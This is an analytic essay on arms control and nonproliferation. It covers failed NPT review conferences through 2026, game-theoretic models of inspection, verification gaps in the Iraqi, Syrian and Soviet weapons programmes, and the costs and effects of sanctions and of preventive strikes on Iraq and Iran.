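The treaty may also make states outside it less likely to build the bomb. If most of a country's neighbours have renounced the bomb and accepted inspections, the country has less reason to build one, whether or not it has signed. Comparing members with non-members would miss this effect and understate how much the treaty reduces risk. Nobody can observe a world without the treaty, so the comparison's net error remains unknown.

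### The treaty after its third failed conference

A different dispute blocked agreement at each of the treaty's last three review conferences. The United States blocked it in 2015 over a proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia did so in 2022 over references to the Ukrainian nuclear power station it was occupying. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes the latest failure, in May 2026. The final draft said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. American diplomats insisted on keeping that sentence, but Iran rejected it and also objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, withdrew the text without a vote when he saw there was no consensus.

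Iran was one of several obstacles. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia, China and Iran then blocked even an agreement on how to improve the review process. Russia also objected to a call in earlier drafts for North Korea to give up its weapons, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). A passage on nuclear sharing, under which NATO allies host American bombs, shrank from draft to draft and then disappeared. In *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (2026), Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that blaming Iran hides the draft's weaknesses. Goodman, by contrast, sees the deadlock as a reason to keep regional disputes from dominating these conferences.

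The nuclear powers have also dropped limits on themselves. New START, the last treaty to cap American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. The two countries had accepted limits of some kind since 1972. *A Broken Bargain?*, from the British think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly treat the Nonproliferation Treaty's promises of disarmament and restraint as separate, though they were supposed to support each other.

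Do called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". SWP disagreed in August. Delegates still stressed the nonproliferation treaty's importance in their closing statements after the talks collapsed, and SWP thinks nearly every government still wants the number of nuclear-armed states to stay small. It also doubts that the end of New START will destroy the nonproliferation treaty. It worries more that Russia and China will use their arsenals to deter intervention in wars of expansion, and that allies will lose confidence in American protection.

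Assessments from the autumn were gloomier about the diplomacy. In October, Arms Control Today's *Out of the Ashes* (2026) described the review process as "becoming irrelevant". In November, Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026) found continuing divisions over disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful nuclear energy. Iranian members of parliament debated leaving the treaty that month, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026), though foreign ministry spokesman Esmail Baghaei said the authorities had not decided to leave.

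National policy is a better warning sign than a failed conference, which doesn't give anyone a bomb. Politicians in Poland, Finland, Germany and, once again, Sweden have discussed whether their countries might eventually need nuclear options independent of the United States and France. South Korea and Japan are having similar debates. SWP has seen no evidence that the European states are making technical preparations, and knows of no American ally that has decided to build the bomb. But South Korea now has American permission to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel for civilian use, which would shorten the work if it decided to build one. Ukraine's experience may also make a decision to build the bomb easier to defend, because Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its Soviet warheads, and later invaded it.

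### Restraint by consent

Nuclear nonproliferation has been a large but incomplete success. Perhaps two dozen states could have the bomb today and don't, though the Nonproliferation Treaty may deserve only some of the credit. Most of these states have never faced a physical barrier that would permanently stop a determined government. They don't have the bomb because their leaders have repeatedly judged that they were better off without it, and a war or a broken alliance could change that judgment.

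Governments that already have the bomb show little sign of giving it up. By late 2026, 75 countries had ratified a newer treaty banning nuclear weapons for all states, but all nine nuclear-armed states boycotted its first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. A state without the bomb can decide to build it in any year, but of the ten states that have built it, only South Africa has given it up.

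## Detecting a violation

A government that has renounced a weapon can secretly change its mind, so other governments need a way to find out. Their chance of finding out must also be high enough that cheating isn't worth the risk.

### The inspection game

Suppose a government gains G if it breaks a treaty and nobody notices, loses L if inspectors catch it, and neither gains nor loses if it complies. If the chance of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. This is below zero, so cheating doesn't pay, when

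p > G/(G + L)

If a secret stock of nerve gas is worth 2 units to a government and the penalty for being caught is 3, inspectors need a better than 40 percent chance of finding it to deter the government from keeping it. A nuclear weapon that let the government dominate its region might be worth 297 units. With the same penalty, inspectors would need a better than 99 percent chance. A penalty ten times larger would only lower this to about 91 percent.

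Inspectors must also have a reason to inspect. Suppose an inspection costs c and always finds a violation, while an undetected violation does the inspecting side harm H. If that side thinks the chance of a violation is q, it will inspect only when q × H is more than c. But if it stops inspecting, cheating becomes worthwhile again. When each side reacts to the other, the government ends up cheating with probability c/H, which is 1 percent if c is 1 and H is 100. A heavier penalty lets the inspectors inspect less often but doesn't reduce the cheating. A permanent agency can avoid this problem by committing to a fixed rate of inspection above G/(G + L), whether or not it suspects anyone.

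Detection also has to come before the government finishes the weapon. The IAEA therefore aims to notice within a month if fresh plutonium or highly enriched uranium goes missing. It allows a year for low-enriched uranium, which needs more processing before it can be used in a bomb.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspectors could make p very high if they could go anywhere at any time. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why governments rarely allow this.

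In their model, state B can spend k in each period on a secret weapons programme, which succeeds with probability λ. If it doesn't succeed, state A notices the work with probability τ. Once B has the weapon, A always finds out. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, B complies if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λW − k

Here W is how much better off B would be with the weapon than if A caught and punished B. S is the most that A can offer B for complying, which B loses if A detects a violation. With invented values of 50 for W, 6 for S, 1 for k and 10 percent for λ, A needs a 63 percent chance of detecting a violation in each period. If B's engineers improve, so that λ rises to 13 percent and nothing else changes, A needs a 90 percent chance.

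Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement, and they call the corresponding maximum the security requirement. Inspectors who visit a missile factory may learn about other weapons made there, or how best to bomb it. If they learn too much, A may do better by attacking than by keeping the agreement, so B refuses to let them in. If A needs a 63 percent chance of detection and the inspections B can safely accept provide only 50 percent, the two sides can't make a deal, even though both would prefer one to an arms race.

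The model implies that if inspections revealed no other secrets, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. B could accept inspections intrusive enough that it had no hope of cheating undetected. This assumes that sufficiently intrusive inspections can find anything, which is more plausible for missile factories than for a few vials in a freezer.

Negotiations between the world wars fit the argument fairly well. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so the naval powers agreed on limits that spies and newspapers could check. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspectors, and Britain resisted inspection because it didn't want others to learn how far its stocks of war material had run down.

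The United States and the Soviet Union later found a way around the problem for intermediate-range missiles. In the early 1980s the Americans proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

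Mikhail Gorbachev had also come to power in 1985, so the new inspection method may not be the full explanation. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that political change inside a country can itself lead rivals to risk an agreement with intensive verification.

### Weapons that resemble ordinary industry

The trade-off is worse for some dual-use technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) attributes the difference to how easily outsiders can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and to its integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look exposes more military and commercial secrets when the technology is widely used.

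They applied this to 24 weapons technologies, some of which changed category over time. The table gives examples.

| Technology | Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles from 1970 | Yes | No | Limits, at first without inspectors |
| Nuclear material | No | No | Treaty with intrusive inspections |
| Warships | Yes | Yes | Limits that relied on intelligence |
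| Cyber weapons, drones, anti-satellite weapons | No | Yes | No agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last combination a "dead zone". The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. Inspections might have settled whether a given spacecraft was a weapon, but the Reagan administration thought they would reveal too much about American military satellites. The talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so the worsening relations that followed it don't fully explain the failure.

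Nuclear technology is also hard to judge from outside, because enrichment plants can make both reactor fuel and material for bombs. But most countries keep their nuclear technology separate from the rest of their industry and armed forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but they didn't mention any wider military risk. They also saw an advantage in letting Moscow check that they weren't building a bomb.

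The theory is better at explaining how closely states can check an agreement than whether they will sign one. It puts modern biotechnology in the dead zone, yet states agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count the convention as support for the theory because it has serious verification problems. That interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to refute.

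### What nuclear inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq was a member of the NPT throughout the 1980s, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its declared reactors and found no material missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was enriching uranium in buildings it hadn't declared, some of them at the same research centre. One of its methods used large electromagnets, an approach the Americans had dropped after the Manhattan Project. The inspectors' job was to check declared material, so they had little chance of finding material Iraq hadn't declared.

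Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War exposed its nuclear weapons programme. The UN Security Council then gave inspectors much wider powers in Iraq, and they dismantled what they found. For other countries, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997. States that accept it declare more of their nuclear activities, including mining uranium and making centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for particles of enriched uranium. But the protocol binds only states that agree to it, and Iran stopped applying it in 2021.

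Sampling had already helped in North Korea, where in 1992 it suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. Other discoveries came from outside the inspections. An Iranian exile group publicised a secret enrichment plant in 2002, and Israel bombed a hidden Syrian reactor in 2007. Nobody knows how many programmes have escaped notice.

Inspectors look mainly for the production of bomb material, because the later work of building a weapon can take place in small laboratories, as Herzog and David Allison note. A ban on that later work would be much harder to check. Coe and Vaynman point out that inspectors might have to search many military bases and a government could pass off tests of bomb components as ordinary explosives research.

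In Iraq after 1991, giving inspectors better access could also endanger Saddam Hussein. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept blocking inspections. Most disputes concerned Saddam's palaces and the Special Security Office, which both hid his weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had people on some inspection teams and reportedly used visits to contact plotters. American officials mostly took his obstruction as evidence that he had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

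Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war. The recordings of Saddam's meetings support the claim about inspections, since he and his officials discussed the danger from inspectors. It is less certain that there would have been no war. Removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and he planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so a clean report might not have satisfied the American government for long.

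### Chemical stocks and the problem of undeclared weapons

Chemical inspectors have had more success with weapons that governments admitted to owning. In July 2023 the United States finished destroying its stockpile, the last of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents that members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had declared. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) verified the destruction, but they can't count shells that a government has left off its list.

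Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international mission had removed them by mid-2014. Inspectors then found traces of agents that Syria hadn't declared, and Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. In 2017 sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators blamed the Syrian government. The convention lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but for decades no member used this power.

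Inspectors had questioned Syria about its declaration for a decade, but they got better answers and much better access only after a new government replaced Bashar al-Assad's in December 2024. The British Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that Syria and the OPCW destroyed 42 munitions in August 2026. Syria has also regained the rights that other members suspended in 2021. But Britain says that remnants of the old programme still have to be destroyed and that investigators still have to identify those responsible for past attacks. The Ministry of Defence's *International experts convene in London to tackle evolving chemical weapons threats* quotes the OPCW's director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, who partly credits political will for the progress.

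Small amounts are even harder to detect. Inspectors can verify the destruction of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons and still have almost no chance of finding enough to fill a small bottle. Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile, about 40,000 tonnes, in 2017. According to the British government, Russia used the nerve agent Novichok in England the next year. A woman named Dawn Sturgess died after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained it. Russia denies responsibility.

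### Biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has 189 members but no independent inspection body, as Prior writes in *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (2026). Even good inspectors would find violations difficult to detect, because the same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon, and a laboratory can destroy its stocks before a visit and regrow them from a small sample.

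The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme. From about 1973 it hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that supposedly made medicines and vaccines. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. American intelligence suspected an illegal programme but couldn't prove it.

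The best evidence came from people who had worked in the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described it. British and American experts visited several sites in 1991 and saw equipment that suited weapons work better than the peaceful research their hosts described. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992, twenty years after the Soviet Union had signed the ban. The visits suggest that inspections can help, at least when someone has already told the inspectors which sites to visit.

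For decades, governments have discussed adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). Talks on a binding protocol collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected it. A working group is now preparing recommendations for a review conference in 2027, and verification is one of its seven subjects. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after the August session the group had only five days of negotiation left to finish its report. Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science, but they still disagreed sharply about controls on transfers of biological materials and equipment. That account gives no sign that they were close to creating an inspectorate.

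Novosti's *LAVROV UPOZORIO* reports that Russia says it wants a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism. Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Russia, China and 16 other countries also asked the UN Secretary-General to review the 1989 procedure he uses to investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks. That procedure deals with the use of weapons, so even an improved version would not have uncovered Biopreparat.

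The table compares what the three regimes could see.

| | Nuclear | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|---|
| What inspectors count | Uranium and plutonium | Declared weapons and some industrial chemicals | No inspectors |
| Where they can go | Declared sites, plus others where the state has agreed | Declared sites, plus others if a member demands it | Nowhere |
| Violation that went undetected or unproven for years | Iraq's enrichment before 1991 | Part of Syria's stocks and production | The Soviet programme |
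| Main source of exposure | Defeat in war | Samples, later attacks and a change of government | An accident and defectors |

### The race between hiding and revealing

New technology could change what any of these regimes can detect. In 2025, Allison and Herzog built a simple model of the nuclear case with two scores. The first, P, is for technologies that help a state hide a bomb programme, such as 3-D printing and AI that can replace some of the experts a programme would need. It starts at 20 and rises along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120. The second, D, is for technologies that reveal programmes, such as heat-sensing satellites and automated analysis of trade records. It starts at 50 and rises in steps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis, as they did with the Additional Protocol after the discovery of Iraq's secret programme.

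The chance of detecting a secret programme depends on the gap between the two scores:

0.10 + 0.90/(1 + e^(0.4 × (P − D)))

Detection is almost certain at the start. The chance falls to 55 percent when detection and hiding have equal scores, and to about 12 percent when hiding is 10 points ahead. It never falls below 10 percent, because a spy or defector might always reveal the programme. Allison and Herzog assume that some state tries to build a bomb in secret about once every 20 years. They based this rate on guesses about ten capable states, and it roughly matches the known cases since 1991.

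They then calculated the chance of at least one undetected programme within ten years. "Large early upgrades" means three big improvements in detection, in years 1, 3 and 6, instead of the two small ones on the ordinary path. In the last two columns, states make up to four times as many attempts once hiding becomes much easier than detection.

| Initial doubling time for hiding technology | Ordinary detection | Large early upgrades | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Large early upgrades, more attempts |
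|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

Early investment in detection works very well if concealment technology improves slowly, but barely works if it improves as fast as the best AI systems were improving in 2025. In that case, Allison and Herzog expect better results from limiting the spread of the enabling technology and giving states fewer reasons to want the bomb.

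The 0.3 percent figure depends on stopping the calculation after ten years. With the slowest growth, hiding overtakes ordinary detection after about 6.3 years. The large upgrades delay this by about four years, to just after the calculation ends, and governments would have to keep improving detection to delay it further. The number of attempts matters even more. With one attempt every 20 years and at least a 10 percent chance of detection, no improvement in hiding can raise the ten-year risk above about 36 percent. The 76 percent figure comes from assuming that more states will try.

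Allison and Herzog present their model as an aid to thinking rather than a forecast. They chose many of the numbers for plausibility, treated attempts as independent, and left out alliances and regional rivalries. Their most doubtful assumption is probably that secret nuclear programmes become easier to hide at the general pace of AI progress. A better language model may help design a centrifuge, but an enrichment plant still needs uranium and gives off heat. AI might also improve detection more steadily than their model allows, if agencies adopt it without waiting for the next crisis.

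### Large programmes and small ones

Verification can give timely warning of a large programme, but only weak assurance that a small one doesn't exist. Suppose governments think there is a 10 percent chance that a country is cheating. If inspectors would find a large programme 90 percent of the time, a clean inspection lowers that estimate to about 1 percent. If they would find a small laboratory only 20 percent of the time, it lowers the estimate only to about 8 percent. If governments think the country can hide everything, a clean inspection doesn't change their estimate at all. American intelligence agencies reasoned much like this about Iraq in 2002. They had little direct evidence of continuing weapons programmes, but they expected to find little because Iraq had hidden so much before.

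Large programmes usually need many workers, purchases and buildings, which give inspectors and spies more to notice. Biopreparat shows that such programmes can still go undetected where civilian industry provides good cover. Kemp's cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant is an intermediate case, since it needs uranium and skilled staff but a satellite could easily miss it.

How small a violation inspectors must be able to find also depends on the rule they are checking. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. One hidden bomb adds little to a permitted arsenal of 100, but it could greatly strengthen a country whose neighbours have none. Complete prevention sets the limit at zero for every forbidden actor, so inspectors have to find even the smallest violations, which they are most likely to miss.

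## Enforcing the rule: sanctions and preventive war

Discovering a violation changes little unless somebody acts on it. In the inspection game, a government that faces no punishment loses nothing if inspectors catch it, so it can expect to gain from cheating unless detection is certain.

Inspectors can't punish anyone. The IAEA's board can refer a state to the UN Security Council. It did this with Iran in September 2026, for the first time in 20 years, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The Council can order sanctions, which are restrictions on trade, finance or aid, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. If sanctions fail or are never imposed, governments that oppose the weapon have to accept it or use force.

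A threat costs little if it works, because nobody has to carry it out, but carrying out one that fails can cost more than the rest of the nonproliferation regime. The IAEA spends roughly $200 million a year on safeguards worldwide. By late October 2026, the American military had spent more than $47 billion on the war with Iran (Stewart, 2026, *US costs of Iran war rise to over $47 billion*), enough to pay for more than two centuries of safeguards at that rate.

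### Sanctions that nobody has to impose

American sanctions rarely stop a weapons programme that has already started. In *Stopping the Bomb* (2018), political scientist Nicholas Miller found that they succeeded in only three of 22 cases, or 14 percent (discussed in Saunders, Coe and colleagues, *Roundtable XI-9*, 2019). The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002.

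Miller had argued earlier, in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), that this record leaves out most of what sanctions achieve. Leaders consider the likely punishment before they start a programme. Those whose countries depend on American trade, aid or protection have a lot to lose, so they don't start, and the United States never has to sanction them. The governments that do start mostly expected sanctions and decided they could bear them.

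Suppose 40 governments want a bomb. Thirty depend heavily on the United States, and the threat of sanctions keeps them from starting. The other ten start anyway, and sanctions stop one of them. Someone who looks only at the sanctions imposed sees one success in ten, although the policy has stopped 31 governments out of 40.

The threat also has to be credible. From 1976 Congress passed laws requiring the government to cut off aid to countries that took certain steps towards a bomb. Miller's comparison of countries between 1950 and 2000 supports his claim that the threat deterred dependent states once these laws were in place. Since the late 1970s, he says, only inward-looking governments with few ties to the United States have pursued the bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) notes that the United States has not had to sanction any partner's government for seeking nuclear weapons since the Indian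 and Pakistani tests of 1998.

If Miller is right, sanctions should change a government's mind mainly when they come as a surprise. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American threat of sanctions was credible, and both yielded to it. Iraq and, for a time, Iran backed down when many countries joined the sanctions and made them heavier than either government had expected. Miller argues in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) that civilian nuclear power can also make a state easier to punish. A country with reactors has more to lose from sanctions, and its programme attracts monitoring.

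Reviewers of Miller's book mostly accept that sanctions deter, but they question how much of states' nuclear restraint sanctions explain. Julia Macdonald points out that the main nuclear exporters began coordinating their controls around the time Congress passed its sanctions laws. Matthew Fuhrmann raises a similar concern about the effect of the NPT, which came into force in 1970. Miller's result holds when he accounts for which states had joined, but the treaty may have changed the behaviour of every state, including those outside it. A comparison of the years before and after 1976 can't easily separate these causes.

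Jayita Sarkar doubts that the threat was as consistent as Miller suggests. The Carter administration granted waivers so that India could keep receiving nuclear fuel. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States gave Pakistan military aid and largely ignored its bomb programme. Any government that expected to become useful to Washington could have hoped for the same treatment.

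Miller's argument shows that the low success rate is poor evidence against sanctions. It doesn't show how many governments sanctions deterred, because a leader who fears sanctions and one who never wanted a bomb behave the same way. The best evidence is in the records of governments that considered a programme and worried about the American response, but such records are scarce. Macdonald notes that the book documents American thinking in more detail than that of the governments under threat.

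### What sanctions do to civilians

Sanctions strong enough to frighten a government usually hurt its people too. The most disputed case is Iraq, which was under a UN embargo from August 1990, when it invaded Kuwait, until 2003. After the 1991 war, the Security Council made lifting the embargo depend largely on Iraq's disarmament. Food and medicine were exempt, but Iraq could barely sell the oil that paid for them until an oil-for-food programme started at the end of 1996. Denis Halliday, who coordinated UN humanitarian work in Iraq, resigned in protest in 1998.

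Nobody has a reliable count of how many people died because of the sanctions on Iraq. Critics often blamed them for the deaths of half a million Iraqi children, a figure that came from a 1999 survey UNICEF conducted with the Iraqi government in most of the country. Surveys after 2003 found no rise in child mortality close to that large, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the government had manipulated the earlier data. Iraqis still suffered under the sanctions. Incomes collapsed, hospitals ran short of supplies and many families depended on government rations.

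Exemptions don't fully protect civilians. American sanctions on Iran allowed sales of medicine, but many banks refused to handle the payments because they feared American penalties, and some patients couldn't get specialised drugs.

Miller's theory implies that most of this harm occurs where sanctions are least likely to change policy. Sanctions work best as a threat against dependent states, which comply before any are imposed, so the people who suffer live mainly under governments that are hard to influence. Defenders of sanctions could reply that the threat would lose credibility if the United States never carried it out, so suffering in one country may help to deter another. That is possible, but it means that civilians in the sanctioned country suffer for a benefit that mostly goes to others.

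### Osirak, 1981

Preventive attacks have the same purpose as sanctions but try to remove the capability directly. On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. The Israeli government believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Later evidence suggests that Iraq wanted the reactor mainly to gain the experience it would need if it ever acquired a better plutonium reactor that was free of inspectors. Reiter, in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, also doubts that Osirak was well equipped to produce plutonium.

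The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Israel lost no aircraft. These losses were small compared with those of a war, and the raid ended Iraq's chances of using that reactor.

Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb. Drawing on new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack pushed Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also triggered a secret weapons programme that hadn't existed before. According to RealClearWorld's *The New Conventional Wisdom on Osirak?* (2012), Saddam set up this well-funded programme within about three months, out of sight of the IAEA. A decade later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

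Delay can therefore be a poor measure of success. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a government will decide to build a bomb, which would then take it five years. An air strike increases the time to eight years but also makes the government angry and afraid, which raises the chance that it decides to build one to 60 percent. The country can't have a bomb for the first eight years, but after that a bomb is three times as likely as it would have been without the attack.

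The attack's defenders can point out that Iraq had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990, and that the war over Kuwait exposed and ended the programme. The raid was enormously valuable if Osirak would otherwise have led to a plutonium bomb by that year. But that depends on Iraq having had a serious weapons programme in 1981, which the newer evidence calls into question. Israel also couldn't have counted on Saddam starting another war before his engineers finished a bomb.

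Israel's raid on Iraq's nuclear reactor came to look acceptable over time. In *Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear Reactor*, Farley thinks this made it easier for the United States and others to consider preventive attacks.

### Iraq, 2003

The American government told the public in 2002 that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. UN inspectors returned that November, after four years away. In March 2003 the head of the IAEA reported that the inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later.

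After the invasion, a large American-led search team found that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, only some old chemical shells. The war therefore destroyed no active weapons programme, so there was no delay to measure. It did remove Saddam, who had hoped to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, but sanctions and inspections were holding him back when the invasion began.

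The fighting and the civil war that followed killed nearly 4,500 American troops and far more Iraqis. By the end of 2011, when American forces left, the Iraq Body Count project had recorded more than 100,000 violent civilian deaths. Estimates based on household surveys are much higher and more disputed. The Congressional Research Service put the direct cost to the United States at about $815 billion through 2014, not counting most of the later cost of veterans' care.

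Osirak and the 2003 Iraq war show different ways in which bad intelligence makes prevention expensive. Israel attacked a real reactor in 1981 but may have misjudged its purpose. The 2003 war was meant to eliminate weapons that didn't exist, so better planning couldn't have achieved that aim. The American government also had other motives, and some of the war's cost should arguably be attributed to them. But without the fear of weapons, it would have had much more trouble persuading Congress and its allies.

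### Iran, 2025 and 2026

In December 2024, Marion Messmer of the think tank Chatham House argued in *Why Israel should be wary of a strike on Iran's nuclear programme* that the 1981 raid on Osirak showed the risks of miscalculation. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and American bombers joined on 22 June.

Much more was known about Iran's programme than about Iraq's. The IAEA estimated that on 13 June Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, a far higher level than power stations need. That stock contained about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, roughly ten significant quantities. But American intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building a weapon, and Iran has always denied wanting one.

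The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, and hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan. Israel also killed senior nuclear scientists. President Trump called the destruction total. At the end of June 2025, Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months. In July, a Pentagon spokesman said the attacks had set the programme back one to two years.

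*US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*, a May 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, gives American intelligence estimates of how long Iran would need to build a bomb once it decided to. The estimate was three to six months before the June 2025 attacks and nine months to a year afterwards, so the attacks added roughly half a year. If Iran never starts, it can remain without a bomb for much longer than that. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October 2026 that the IAEA had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged site since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026).

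The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Vice-President J. D. Vance wrote two days later that the goal was to make sure Iran could never obtain a nuclear weapon. After two months of war, the American estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb was still nine months to a year. Most of the new American attacks had hit conventional forces, and few large nuclear targets remained that were easy and safe to destroy. The White House claimed a benefit that this estimate doesn't measure, saying the war had removed the military shield around the programme. According to Bulin, in *Reuters*, Secretary of State Marco Rubio similarly argued that the damage to Iran's air defences had left it less able to protect its nuclear sites if it ever rushed to build a bomb.

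The enriched uranium is still unaccounted for. The IAEA thinks that about half of the 60 percent material was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it hasn't been able to check. According to Arab News, which cites the agency's November report, inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September 2026 but no other site. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile*, describes another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to see it the next day, when the bombing began. They have never been inside and don't know exactly where it is. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) stresses that the 440.9 kilograms is a historical figure, and that failing to verify the uranium doesn't prove that Iran has diverted it.

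Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said on 15 November 2026 that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was permanently over. He suspected that the request was meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whatever his motives, an inspector's report on a bombed tunnel would help someone planning to bomb it again, so Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security is much harsher in the middle of a war.

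The war was still under way in early December. President Trump announced a preliminary peace deal in June, but American strikes had resumed by July, and Euronews' *US launches new strikes on Iran as Trump claims progress in talks* (2026) reported more on 7 November. In July, American intelligence thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026). On 4 December, the Strait of Hormuz was closed and the American navy was blockading Iranian ports. Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government, as CBS News' *Live Updates* reported.

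The June 2025 fighting killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, according to Iranian authorities, and about 30 in Israel. The Straits Times' *The costs of the Iran war* (2026) put deaths in the 2026 war in the thousands by 19 June, before the fighting resumed. In September the Pentagon acknowledged 19 American deaths, but officials told The Washington Post that the number was 22 or 23, according to Mesazhi's *Pentagoni njofton Kongresin se operacionet ndaj Iranit kanë kushtuar 43,6 miliardë dollar*. By late October the official count was 22 dead and 905 injured.

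Estimates of the Iran war's monetary cost vary mainly because they include different expenses. CBS News' *Iran war's true cost closer to $50 billion, not $25 billion* and Geo News' *Iran war bill tops $47 billion* (2026) report most of the official estimates. DeCamp's *Pentagon Estimates the US Has Spent Over $47 Billion on Iran War* (2026), published on a website that opposes the war, gives a much higher independent estimate by Stephen Semler of the Security Policy Reform Institute.

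| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Whose | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | $25 billion | Pentagon testimony | Leaves out some damage to equipment and bases |
| 30 April | About $50 billion | Unnamed American officials | Adds more for munitions and lost equipment |
| July | $37.5 billion | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | The Pentagon's updated total |
| July | $103 billion | Semler | First 120 days, including damage to bases |
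| September | $43.6 billion | US Central Command | Operations, munitions and equipment up to 3 September |
| 28 October | Over $47 billion | Pentagon | Over $29 billion of it for munitions; leaves out damage to bases |

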